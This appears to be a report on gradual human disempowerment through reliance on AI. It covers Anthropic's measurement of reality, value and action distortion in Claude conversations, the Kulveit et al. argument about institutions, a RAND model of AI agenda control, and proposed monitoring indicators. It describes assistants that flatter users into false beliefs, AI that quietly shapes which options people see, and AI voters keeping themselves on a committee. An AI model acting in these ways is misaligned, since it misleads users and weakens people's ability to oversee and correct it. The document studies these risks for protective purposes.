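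Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write the code, or relied on it to fix their errors, averaged below 40%. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 65% or more. But each group was small, and Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these approaches, so the people who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

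The programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the overall gap is better evidence of cause and effect than either the colonoscopy comparison or Anthropic's survey. But the study covered only one sitting, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted a month, or whether the programmers with AI would have caught up once they had used Trio in a real project. They also used a chat assistant that answered questions. An agent that writes, runs and corrects the code itself would leave a learner with even less to do, and the learner might remember less as a result.

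The programmers who used AI had not lost any skill with Trio, because none of them had known it before. This makes the effect difficult to detect by asking people whether their skills have got worse. The Polish doctors had an earlier detection rate of 28.4% to compare with, but a young programmer who has always had an assistant has no such baseline, and may first discover what is missing when the assistant fails.

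## From personal dependence to loss of influence over society

A programmer who can no longer write code by hand can still vote, join a union and complain to the council. Personal dependence on AI therefore doesn't by itself show that people will lose influence over society. The best-known argument for that further step is mainly about institutions, not households. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

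### Why institutions look after people

They start from the premise that governments, companies and cultures mostly give people what they want, though not always fairly. This is partly because people choose how to vote, what to buy and what to watch. Institutions also look after people because they need them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A company that treats its workers badly may lose them.

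Suppose AI can do most of this work better or more cheaply. A company replaces its accountants, and its rivals have to do the same or charge higher prices. The government raises less from taxes on wages and more from taxes on companies that own AI. Everyone still has a vote, but ministers have lost a practical reason to care whether voters are healthy, and voters can no longer put pressure on them by going on strike. People who have lost their wages also have less to spend, so they have less influence over what companies produce.

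Countries whose governments live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. These governments can often ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. This doesn't always happen. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions and still needed its people's work.

In the last step, changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, because each weakens a means by which people could have resisted the others. Companies that need few workers have more money to lobby for laws that make people easier to replace. If AI produces most of the news and entertainment, people may hear less about what they are losing.

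People could lose influence even if they still owned the AI. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a historical parallel in an interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, and few of us regret that, so the parallel doesn't show that losing influence to AI would be a catastrophe.

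### What households add

The economic part of this argument doesn't require any household to depend on AI. A bank could replace its staff with AI even if none of its customers had ever used a chatbot. A family could also consult an assistant about every meal and letter while the parents' employers still needed them just as much. Households do replace some workers themselves, as families did when they bought washing machines and stopped paying laundresses. Similarly, someone whose AI agent compares insurance policies has less need of a broker. But insurers may also automate the broker's job, so a fall in the number of brokers wouldn't show that households had caused it.

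Private reliance could weaken people's influence over institutions in other ways only if four conditions held. Assistants would have to change what people believe, value or do, as well as saving them time. They would have to push many people in much the same direction, or the effects could cancel out. The effects would have to reach the decisions that schools, companies and governments make, and people would have to be unable to reverse the effects.

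### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues looked for altered beliefs, values and actions in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also co-written the gradual disempowerment paper. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion.

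Anthropic illustrates three kinds of distortion with someone who is having trouble in a relationship and asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the person may come to believe something false (reality distortion). If it tells them to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace what they actually care about (value judgment distortion). If it drafts a confrontational message that they send unchanged, they may do something they wouldn't otherwise have done (action distortion).

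The rates in the table are approximate. The last column counts conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion where there was also evidence that it had occurred.

| Distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
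| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

"Potential" means that a conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs, values or actions, not that it did. Sharma and colleagues compare this with seeing a doctor. A patient relies on the doctor for prescriptions and for an understanding of the illness, so the doctor could mislead them at every appointment. The patient isn't harmed as long as the doctor acts in their interest. Similarly, someone who lets Claude write a difficult letter to a sister may get the letter they would have written with more time.

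The researchers looked for distortion that had actually occurred by finding people who had acted on a false belief, or who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted and felt that "it wasn't me". This method must miss many cases, because someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell Claude, and someone who still holds a false belief doesn't know there is anything to report.

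The ratings may also overstate how common severe cases are. Opus came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate could greatly inflate their number. If Opus had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the cases it rated severe.

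These rates are also per conversation, not per person. Someone who starts three conversations a day has about 1,100 in a year. If severe reality distortion potential were spread evenly, more than half of such people would encounter it within a year, but if a small number of people in crisis accounted for most of it, nearly everyone else would never encounter it. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell how concentrated it is. The second case seems more likely, because distortion potential was more common among people who seemed vulnerable or emotionally attached to Claude. That would be a serious problem for those people, but a less direct threat to society's influence over its institutions.

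The researchers also rated dependence and found severe reliance in about one conversation in 2,500, with people asking, for instance, whether to shower or eat first. The more someone seemed to rely on Claude, the more often the conversation had potential for distortion. This is the most direct evidence connecting dependence with disempowerment, but it is only a correlation. A person whose marriage is collapsing may rely heavily on Claude and also misjudge their spouse, without either causing the other.

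### Rising rates and satisfied users

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. People talked more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

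The cause is uncertain. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase took several months, so they alone probably don't explain it. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing their troubles. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of what remained. Signs of actual distortion also rose in the summer of 2025 but fell towards the end of the year. The data end there, so they don't establish whether the overall rise continued. Anthropic reports that each generation of its models has tended to be less sycophantic than the last, though the problem remains.

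Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. But it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to find these conversations would therefore miss some of the worst ones.

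Approval also matters because developers use people's preferences to train a "preference model", which scores possible replies, and then train the assistant to give replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into a disempowering reply. They generated 32 replies to each and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random would be, so the preference model did not strongly encourage such replies but did little to prevent them.

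The researchers suggest that these conversations could affect the economy through teams of people and AI, which people will probably compete with before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams reflect their human members' values less faithfully but win because they are faster, important work could drift away from what people want. The rates give this limited support. Software development came up in about 40% of conversations but had moderate or severe potential less than 1% of the time, compared with roughly 8% for relationships and lifestyle, so the problem is unlikely to show up in programming teams. Conversations about society and culture are more worrying, since about 5% had that potential. In Anthropic's figures, distortion also seemed to have occurred most often in these conversations, at a rate of about one in 150, though nobody knows whether it changed how any of those people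 voted.

### Do the effects add up?

If one tenant's AI assistant makes them too suspicious of their landlord and another's makes them too trusting, the errors may cancel out and leave housing policy unchanged. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives a reason to expect errors that lean the same way. A few companies make most of the agents, so a few models could in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. Voters can remove a reckless president, but they have no similar check on how much risk an agent takes, and they may not find out what it did or why.

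New York's telephones also depended on a small number of machines, but those machines had no effect on what callers said to each other, whereas an AI agent that chooses a household's insurance policy determines which insurer gets the customer. If ten million households use the same agent, a slight bias toward one insurer could shift sales across the whole market.

The evidence from Claude suggests that AI assistants are more likely to divide people's beliefs than to steer everyone towards one conclusion. When Claude distorted people's view of reality, it mostly did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and less often by inventing something new. An assistant that confirms everybody's suspicions would push people further apart, which could make it harder for them to govern together.

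Knowledge may be a stronger link than opinion between personal dependence and loss of influence over society. Researchers at MIT have built a mathematical model in which people who learn something for themselves also add to what everyone knows. Someone who works out how to mend a door might explain it on a repair forum, but someone who gets the answer from an AI agent leaves nothing for the next person to read. In the model, moderately accurate AI can make society better off, while very accurate AI can make it worse off because people have so little reason to learn. Shared knowledge can collapse if people's efforts don't keep it above a certain level. The programmers who learned less about Trio when they had an assistant fit the model's assumption that people learn less when AI helps them. But the model can show only that a collapse is possible, not how close a real society is to one.

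### Five parents on a committee

Moon and Boudreaux, of the American policy research organisation RAND, use social choice theory in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Social choice theory is the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is "decisive" if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is "minimal" if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

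On a school committee of five parents that decides by majority vote, any three can settle a question. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. AI can reduce the parents' influence in three ways.

| What happens | Minimal coalitions | Votes in each | Made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five parents decide | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Software takes over two parents' duties and they leave | 3 | 2 | 3 |
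| Two AI systems join the five parents and can vote | 35 | 4 | 5 |
| Five parents vote on options an AI has prepared | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Moon and Boudreaux call the loss of the two parents human disenfranchisement. Fewer people decide, but all of the voters are still human. Giving votes to the AI systems is AI enfranchisement. Three parents who agreed could previously decide any question, but with the AI systems voting they need a fourth vote, and two parents can win if both AI systems vote with them.

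The last row, AI agenda control, has the same numbers as the first. An AI can influence the result by leaving an option out, but it can also do so when every option is included. Suppose the committee can pay for a library, a playground or a school trip. Two parents rank them in that order. Two prefer the playground, then the trip, then the library, and one prefers the trip, then the library, then the playground. Majorities therefore prefer the library to the playground, the playground to the trip, and the trip to the library. If the committee votes on two options and then sets the winner against the third, the option left until last will win. An AI that draws up the agenda can therefore choose the result, even though people cast every vote.

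A human chair could do the same, and preferences don't often form a loop like this. But agenda control is the most plausible way for private reliance on AI to affect public decisions. If all five parents ask the same assistant to summarise a forty-page budget, and the summary omits the cheapest playground, nobody will propose it, even though the school hasn't adopted AI and every parent still has a vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options they never see.

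The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be an AI with the final say on everything, but it could also be a human dictator or, if the committee required unanimity, all five parents. Counting coalitions is therefore of little use without knowing who is in them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. This can happen even if they remain numerous and prosperous. A committee that can still vote to remove its AI members has not reached that point. But if the committee has five parents and two AI systems, and both systems vote to stay, four of the parents would have to vote for removal.

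Boudreaux gives other reasons people might be unable to reverse the change: they may no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. Reversal would be harder for institutions than for households. Someone who cancels a shopping agent can probably relearn how to do the weekly shop in a month, but a tax office that has dismissed its experienced staff can't train replacements that quickly.

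### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as far too passive, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. English textile workers, for example, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Workers whose jobs AI threatens today are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

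Jedlička also expects the outcome to differ between the European Union, China and the United States, because they have different laws and institutions. Psychologists have found that people who feel a freedom is under threat often try to win it back, a response called reactance. Opposition could become strong enough to redirect AI before the most advanced systems exist, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", as opposed to a technological one.

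This criticism is fair, and the history of household technology supports part of it. The Amish kept telephones out of their homes, and competition regulators moved against Meta before most people had grown attached to its assistant. But the screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed them to write scripts. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that people lose this kind of power as AI takes over their work, so the same strike might achieve little ten years later, and resistance would have to come early.

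Reactance also depends on people noticing a threat. Drivers notice when a car park accepts payment only through an app, but many of the people whose conversations with Claude had the most potential for distortion gave those conversations a thumbs up.

Dependence might produce defenders of AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry. Families whose agents run their shopping, appointments and insurance would have less at stake, but there could be many more of them, and they might well vote against a law restricting agents. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, that crushing a revolt can strengthen those in power, and that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. The paper makes a good case that other futures are possible, but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

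*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that people can respond to a gradual loss of influence as it happens. If an AI or a small group suddenly seized power, it might be too late to respond, but a slow loss gives people time to understand what is happening, and they could use AI to help them. This is reassuring for changes people can see, such as job losses, but seeing a change isn't always enough to stop it. British customers watched their banks close branches for a decade, and most of the branches have gone.

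The essay also warns that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that shares people's aims. A patient would rather have an accurate diagnosis from a machine than a wrong one from a doctor, and much the same could be true of public decisions. Whether handing over control is wise depends partly on whether people can take it back if the AI turns out to have different aims.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) argues that people need not cede power to AI, and that if they do, it will result from collective human decisions. In a sense, dependence on freezers also resulted from collective decisions. But no household that bought a freezer was deciding what supermarkets should sell, and millions of separate choices can have a result that nobody considered. To decide collectively in the fuller sense, people need an occasion to discuss the result itself, as the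 Amish had before communion.

AI could also give people more influence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* imagines a legislature in which each citizen has a personal AI that knows their views, debates with millions of other AIs and asks its owner to vote on the issues they care about most. Someone who works nights and never has time to write to a politician would gain influence, provided that the AI represents them accurately and officials still have a reason to listen. But the AI could also gain control of the agenda, since it would decide which issues to bring to its owner's attention.

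Boudreaux finds that AI has increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations. He writes down his ideas before consulting a model, since he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. The Jigsaw participants described a similar gain in their own lives but rarely felt more able to influence society. A person can become more capable while their group loses control, much as a driver can travel further in a town where nobody can shop on foot anymore.

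The simplest objection is that people can rely on a technology and still govern it. Few households could manage for long without mains electricity, yet governments regulate the companies that supply it, and voters can replace those governments. Dependence often makes people demand more control because they have more to lose. This is a good objection to the claim that reliance is in itself a loss of influence.

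Regulation works less well for AI than for electricity, because officials may use AI to regulate AI. A minister who has to act on a report about an AI company might read a summary written by that company's own assistant, which has no direct equivalent in electricity regulation. The difference is partly one of degree, since regulators have always had to get some of their information from the companies they regulate. Regulators are much better placed if their staff can still read the original report and judge for themselves whether the summary is right.

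## What the cases share, and which stages can be seen early

A government that wants people to be able to manage without AI has to act before they lose that ability, so it matters how early anyone could see the loss coming. Older household technologies are useful evidence because their effects have had decades to appear.

| Case | How it arrived | Routine it entered | Alternative that lapsed | Who came to expect it | Did people reverse course? |
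|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer, Britain | Bought to store home produce | Shopping and meals | Unclear | Supermarkets and kitchen makers | Not on a large scale |
| Washing machine, United States | Bought, often from a door-to-door salesman | The weekly wash | Laundresses and commercial laundries | People used to cleaner clothes | Not on a large scale |
| Telephone, American farms | Farmers often built their own lines | Calls to neighbours and to town | Few by 1920 | Few people, as most farms had none | Yes, many gave it up by 1940, though farms later took it up again |
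| Telephone, lower Manhattan | In place long before the 1975 fire | Talking to friends and family | Unclear; some people visited more | Friends, family and employers | No, service returned after 22 days |
| Telephone, Amish | Some families installed one | Calls for help, gossip | None; people still visited | Few people inside the community | Yes, the church moved it out of the home |
| Mobile phone | Bought, often for emergencies | Arranging to meet, paying, booking | Phone boxes, many bank branches | Friends, banks, car parks | Not on a large scale |
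| Smart speaker | Often a gift or free extra | Music, timers, lights | None | Hardly anyone | Yes, some new users stopped within two weeks |
| Copilot and Meta AI | Added to products people already used | Not known | Not known | Not known | Copilot subscribers could change plan; WhatsApp users couldn't remove Meta AI |
| Chatbots people chose | Opened on a phone or computer, often free | Coursework, emails, programming | Too early to tell | Some professors, perhaps employers | Many people limit their use; nobody has counted how many quit |

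### Who could turn back

Farm families and the Amish gave up the telephone before other people had come to expect them to have one. People who put their smart speaker in a drawer inconvenienced nobody. Turning back was much harder once the laundry, the grocer's van or the bank branch had gone. A business had usually decided to end these services, often because too few customers were left.

This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and causation can run in both directions, since people also abandon an alternative because they like the new technology better. Alternatives can also return, as grocery delivery has, but supermarket customers now mostly order online, which doesn't help someone like Cynthia, who is 90 and has never used the internet.

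How a technology arrived seems to matter less. Scott's (2020) *"Forced selling", domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America* shows that American companies sold most washing machines in the 1920s door to door, a practice the trade called "forced selling". Maytag, the leading manufacturer, had about 6,800 door-to-door salesmen by 1927. Many households came to rely on washing machines they had been pressed to buy, whereas few did so with smart speakers they got for free.

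### Technologies that never became necessary

Most of the older technologies in the table are now in nearly every home, which makes their success look more certain than it was. Suppose ten new devices each reach one home in ten, and three of them become indispensable. A historian who studies only those three will find that each started with a few keen owners, fell in price and then became something nobody could do without, but won't see that the other seven also had keen owners.

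Before small electric motors became cheap, some American entrepreneurs took large vacuum-cleaning machines through the streets in horse-drawn carriages and offered to clean people's homes, as Cowan recounts in her essay for *Invention & Technology*. Others installed central systems in apartment houses and hotels. Both lost out to the portable vacuum cleaner. Freezing food might also have remained a shared service. Marshall's *Collective cooling* describes freezer lockers that dairies and housing companies rented out when a home freezer was still a luxury.

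Scott finds that laundresses and commercial laundries slowed the spread of washing machines between the wars. When manufacturers turned to white-collar customers during the Depression, they faced strong competition from the laundries. In 1935, it would have been reasonable to predict that people would permanently stop washing clothes at home.

Many people also resisted technologies that later became normal. Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, reports that large numbers of American farm men and women opposed the government's electrification programme before the Second World War, or did not buy a full set of electrical appliances. Nearly every farm got electricity in the end, so resistance may only have delayed the change. But families who accepted electric light and refused the electric stove still decided for themselves what to use electricity for.

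It is too early to know which uses of AI will become indispensable, as the freezer did, and which will not, like the vacuum cleaner on a carriage. Researchers who recruit only daily users are likely to overcount the uses that become indispensable.

### What an observer can see, and when

Appropriation is the easiest process to count, but it is a poor measure of dependence. Maytag's salesmen reportedly expected six demonstrations to lead to three home trials and one sale. On those figures, counting the washing machines in homes during the trials would have given three times the number that households kept. Subscriptions that include Copilot resemble those trials, except that Maytag's customers had to sign a contract to keep the machine, whereas Microsoft's had to change plans to remove Copilot. When a company adds an assistant to an app that people already have, there may be no acquisition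 to count.

Even a device that people keep can serve opposite purposes. Rinkinen, Shove and Smits (2017), in *Cold chains in Hanoi and Bangkok*, interviewed 52 middle-class households and looked inside their fridge freezers. Mai, in Bangkok, had packs of eggs from a nearby supermarket, while Duc, in Hanoi, had a whole crate that had come by bus from his home village. An ownership survey would count the two households as the same, but Mai's fridge tied her to the supermarket and Duc's helped him avoid it. The cases therefore directly support the judgment that acquisition is visible early but predicts little.

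Objectification used to be visible to any guest who walked into the kitchen. An AI assistant appears on a screen, and anyone who opens the app can see where the company has put the button. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of AI features added to existing digital services, found assistants presented as available for any task. The note-taking app Notion, for example, used the phrase "Whenever you need me". But only the company can see how many people press the button and how many of them do so intentionally.

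It also matters who chose where a technology is placed. The German couples brought the internet into the living room themselves, which reflected a change in their habits. Meta AI's position in WhatsApp's search bar is evidence of what Meta wants. A user moving a chatbot to the front of their phone is probably a better sign of a growing habit, but this is an inference from the German homes that nobody seems to have tested.

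Incorporation gives the most useful early evidence. Time diaries showed it in the first British studies, and the voice histories of Google Home speakers showed that within about four months people were giving certain commands at regular times of day. Observers can sometimes predict whether a technology will fit into people's routines before they buy it. Haddon describes a British cable television company that wanted to know why few professionals and managers subscribed. The reason was that every package included films, while these people had little free time in midweek, and it came in pieces too short to watch one.

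There is good evidence that routines form within months, but most routines never become a dependence. Taking the technology away briefly can help distinguish the two. The Korean participants who gave up chatbots for four days mostly found it inconvenient, but one student doubted she could write code at all without them. Using these reactions to predict who will be unable to cope in five years is still inference, because nobody has followed people for that long.

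Conversion is the hardest process to see in time. The British groups that decide what households need accepted home internet as a need for working-age adults only after public services had begun sending people to websites. Schools had made demands on pupils earlier, which gave some warning, but one example is weak evidence for a general rule.

AI may make this process harder to see, because many people hide their use. British teleworkers, by contrast, put their equipment where visitors would notice it. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes how graduate student workers at an American university manage what colleagues think of their AI use. All but one of the 36 participants used language models. The interviewers asked how participants' friends used AI, hoping for franker answers than people would give about themselves. Viana and colleagues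 call opting out "available in principle and expensive in practice", since anyone who refuses may fall behind colleagues who don't. If those colleagues keep quiet about how they work, a supervisor may come to expect faster drafts without ever deciding to expect AI. That last step is a guess, but if it is right, students would have to meet the faster pace before anyone had stated it as an expectation.

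### Collingridge's dilemma

An observer can count early on how many households acquire a technology but will learn little from the count, and may learn about other people's expectations only when refusing the technology is already hard. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the general problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him.

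His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the pollution. By the time everyone could see it, change had become difficult. Grocery delivery followed the same pattern. An American town in the 1920s could have kept its delivery vans fairly cheaply. The vans had long gone by 1974, when a time-use expert estimated how long women spent driving and shopping.

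Collingridge thought foresight was mostly hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. A bank that wants to replace its telephone staff with AI could follow this advice by leaving the phones unanswered one day a week for three months before it dismisses anyone. He also recommended keeping several options open and avoiding large systems that take years to build.

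Genus and Stirling describe another of his ideas, the "hedging circle". Electricity planners expect demand to grow, so they build more power stations. People get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast comes true. A bank that expects customers to use AI agents could do the same by closing its telephone line. Most of its customers would soon be using agents, whether or not they wanted to, and the bank's forecast would seem correct.

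In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy objected that Collingridge underestimated how much people can foresee. Croy argued that foresight is a matter of degree. Nobody could predict everything about the electric car in 1990, but people could predict far more than they could about the petrol car in 1908. If people could foresee nothing, they couldn't tell whether keeping a decision correctable was worth the money, because they would have no idea how bad the mistakes might be. Croy more modestly advised including some correctable options among those under development.

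Nobody can list what people will use AI agents for in 2035, which makes the history of freezers and telephones more valuable. Laundries, grocers and banks have all closed older services once enough customers stopped using them, so it is fair to predict that some businesses will do so again.

A more optimistic reply is that governments have controlled many technological risks since the 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, says this is partly because the causes of harm are familiar. Even a new kind of factory emits pollutants that chemists understand. Aviation is complicated, but experts run it through a limited number of organisations, so airlines and regulators can build caution into the whole system. Risks are harder to control when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is as loosely defined as AI.

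Dependence on AI is a hard case on both counts. As in aviation, a few companies supply most of the assistants, so a regulator knows whom to contact. But the alternatives are spread across thousands of schools, surgeries and shops, and nobody is in charge of all of them.

A technology can also change the values people use to judge it. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in computer and camera, to see how people were already giving privacy new meanings. They suggest that following such discussions offers a modest way to anticipate how values will change. Standards of cleanliness changed in a similar way. When Lynn Irving said her washing "cannot wait", she was judging her machine by a standard that washing machines had helped to raise. People who have always had AI help may likewise find a plain, slightly clumsy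 letter unacceptable, and say they need an AI assistant to write a proper one.

### How AI differs from a freezer

AI assistants keep changing after people have adopted them. Viana and colleagues contrast this with household appliances, which stayed the same once people had found a place for them. With a language model, users keep meeting new failures and have to reconsider how far to rely on it. This overstates the difference, because Hand and Shove found that people's ways of using a freezer never settled either. But shops and owners changed what the freezer was for without changing the machine, whereas a company can alter the assistant itself overnight in every home that uses it.

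AI assistants change so quickly that a study of one year's assistants may not describe the next year's. The same speed makes some mistakes unusually easy to correct. A company that finds its assistant flattering people can release a less flattering version within weeks, whereas a bank can't reopen a branch that quickly. AI therefore escapes only part of Collingridge's dilemma, because the arrangements that people and institutions have built around the software are still hard to change.

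An assistant also serves many purposes. Beacock and colleagues interviewed daily users, including Lotte, a German flight attendant who used AI to make music and become a DJ, and Teddy, an American who used it to analyse people's LinkedIn profiles and plan how an interview with them might go. Smartphones have many uses too, so this difference from earlier technologies is one of degree. Someone who uses AI for many tasks can depend on it for one and hardly need it for the rest, and you can't tell which one from their total hours of use.

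Freezers in the 1970s kept no record of their use, so fieldworkers had to persuade families to keep diaries. Chatbots normally do record their use, and an AI company can see the time of every message from millions of people. These records should make incorporation much easier to detect early, but they belong to a company with an interest in the result and don't show whether the user could have asked a neighbour instead.

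Finally, AI agents can act without being prompted each time. A washing machine does nothing until somebody loads it, so the number of washes is a reasonable measure of how much a family uses it. An agent with permission to reorder washing powder and accept dentist's appointments may work for months without anyone opening the app. The number of messages the owner sends, which was the best measure of use for earlier assistants, could therefore fall while the household hands over more of its arrangements. This is an inference from how agents work, because researchers have not yet studied them in homes for long enough to test it.

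## What a monitoring programme would measure

Suppose a software company announces that its programmers now use AI to write all their code. That 100% adoption rate could include both programmers who decide exactly what to build, read the AI's code and send half of it back, and programmers who accept whatever it produces.

David Krueger co-wrote the paper that set out the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* (January 2026), he uses a similar example to argue that many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment don't distinguish between uses of AI that empower people and uses that disempower them.

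Krueger suggests supplementing the adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. An interviewer could ask programmers what AI output they last rejected and why. The programme could also measure whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can get an AI to paint the picture they had in mind has more control than one who picks the best of twenty unpredictable images. Even a powerful tool may give its owner no power, as in Krueger's example of an AI that hands you a remote control for the universe without telling you what the buttons do.

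National surveys mostly count users. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. The second figure is closer to what a monitoring programme needs, but someone may say this after an evening of asking AI questions they could have answered themselves, and still manage well without it.

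### Six indicators

The six measurements below would be better than adoption figures for judging whether people rely on AI usefully or are losing influence. Researchers have tried some of them separately, but nobody has shown that they work as a set.

| Indicator | Instrument | Who holds the data | Warning | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to go without | Paid breaks from AI and a yearly survey | Researchers and pollsters | More people can't finish ordinary tasks | The tasks are new and nobody did them before AI |
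| Unaided skill | Repeated tests without AI | Schools, hospitals, professional bodies | Scores fall, or beginners no longer reach the old standard | Different people took the test, or the skill no longer matters |
| Survival of non-AI alternatives | Callers who try to complete a task without AI | Businesses and public services, though anyone can call | Fewer callers succeed, or they wait longer | A better service that doesn't use AI has replaced the old one |
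| Outside expectation | Job advertisements, course rules and interviews | Employers, universities, recruitment sites | People lose marks or work for declining AI | The job or course is itself about AI |
| Approval without review | Deliberate errors planted among AI recommendations | The institution making the decisions | Staff miss more errors than before | The errors are harder to spot |
| Ability to restore human decision-making | Drills in which staff work without AI | The institution and its regulator | Staff complete fewer cases at each drill | The cases are more complicated than last year's |

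Researchers could measure people's ability to go without AI by adapting Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Participants would list the tasks they had to do that fortnight, and researchers would count how many they finished, did badly or dropped. Researchers would also ask people who refused to join why they refused. The yearly survey should name particular products. In early 2023, "a day without AI" could mean staying off one website, but it may now mean avoiding a search engine as well. More people could therefore find such a day difficult even if they relied on chatbots no more than before.

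Tests of unaided skill need to start early. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal reason, in an index for someone who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = what the person could originally achieve alone − what they can now expect to achieve with the AI's advice

The index values both outcomes by the goals the person had at the start. Suppose a woman choosing a pension could originally have got one worth 70 points to her. If the AI helps her get one worth 80, the index is −10 and she is better off, but if it steers her to one worth 60, the index is +10. Real pensions can't be scored this precisely, but researchers would still need a baseline from before she had the AI, which they can't get if they first test her after five years of use. They would also need to test her without AI, because she could get a pension worth 80 with its help and still be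 unable to choose one during an outage.

To measure whether alternatives survive, callers could ring the same 200 surgeries, banks and councils each spring and try to book an appointment, dispute a payment or obtain a paper form. They would record whether they succeeded and how long it took, so a telephone line that nobody answers would count as closed. This would give the share of services with a usable alternative, a figure Age UK didn't have. The callers would also have to note what had replaced a closed service, because a bank that shuts a branch when customers prefer its app makes life harder for some of them but doesn't necessarily make them rely on AI.

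Necessity surveys recorded the need for a mobile phone only after most people had one, so a programme should ask about specific demands to use AI. Interviewers might ask people whether a teacher, employer or official expected them to use AI in the past month, and what would have happened if they had said no. Asking supervisors each year how long they allow for a first draft could reveal unstated expectations that people will use AI.

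Krueger suggests testing whether people "rubber-stamp" AI decisions by sending them examples they ought to reject. An office that uses AI to draft decisions on housing benefit could include five wrong drafts in every hundred, including one that denies help to a family whose income is below the limit. A colleague would stop these drafts from reaching claimants. Staff should also be tested with the same errors in drafts written by people. If they miss just as many of those, the problem is careless checking in general.

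A reply to Krueger's post warns that such tests mostly catch failures somebody expected. Staff might spot an error and report it to managers who take months to respond, or who avoid responding because they fear legal liability. The office should therefore also record how long each reported error takes to correct.

Drills would test whether people could take decisions back from AI. Hospitals already practise working on paper in case their computers fail, and a tax office could have its staff assess returns without AI for one day a year. RAND's count of decisive coalitions could help identify who is able to order a longer return to human decisions. But, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. A minister's right to switch the system off would be of little use if staff could no longer do the work without it.

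### How many people to ask

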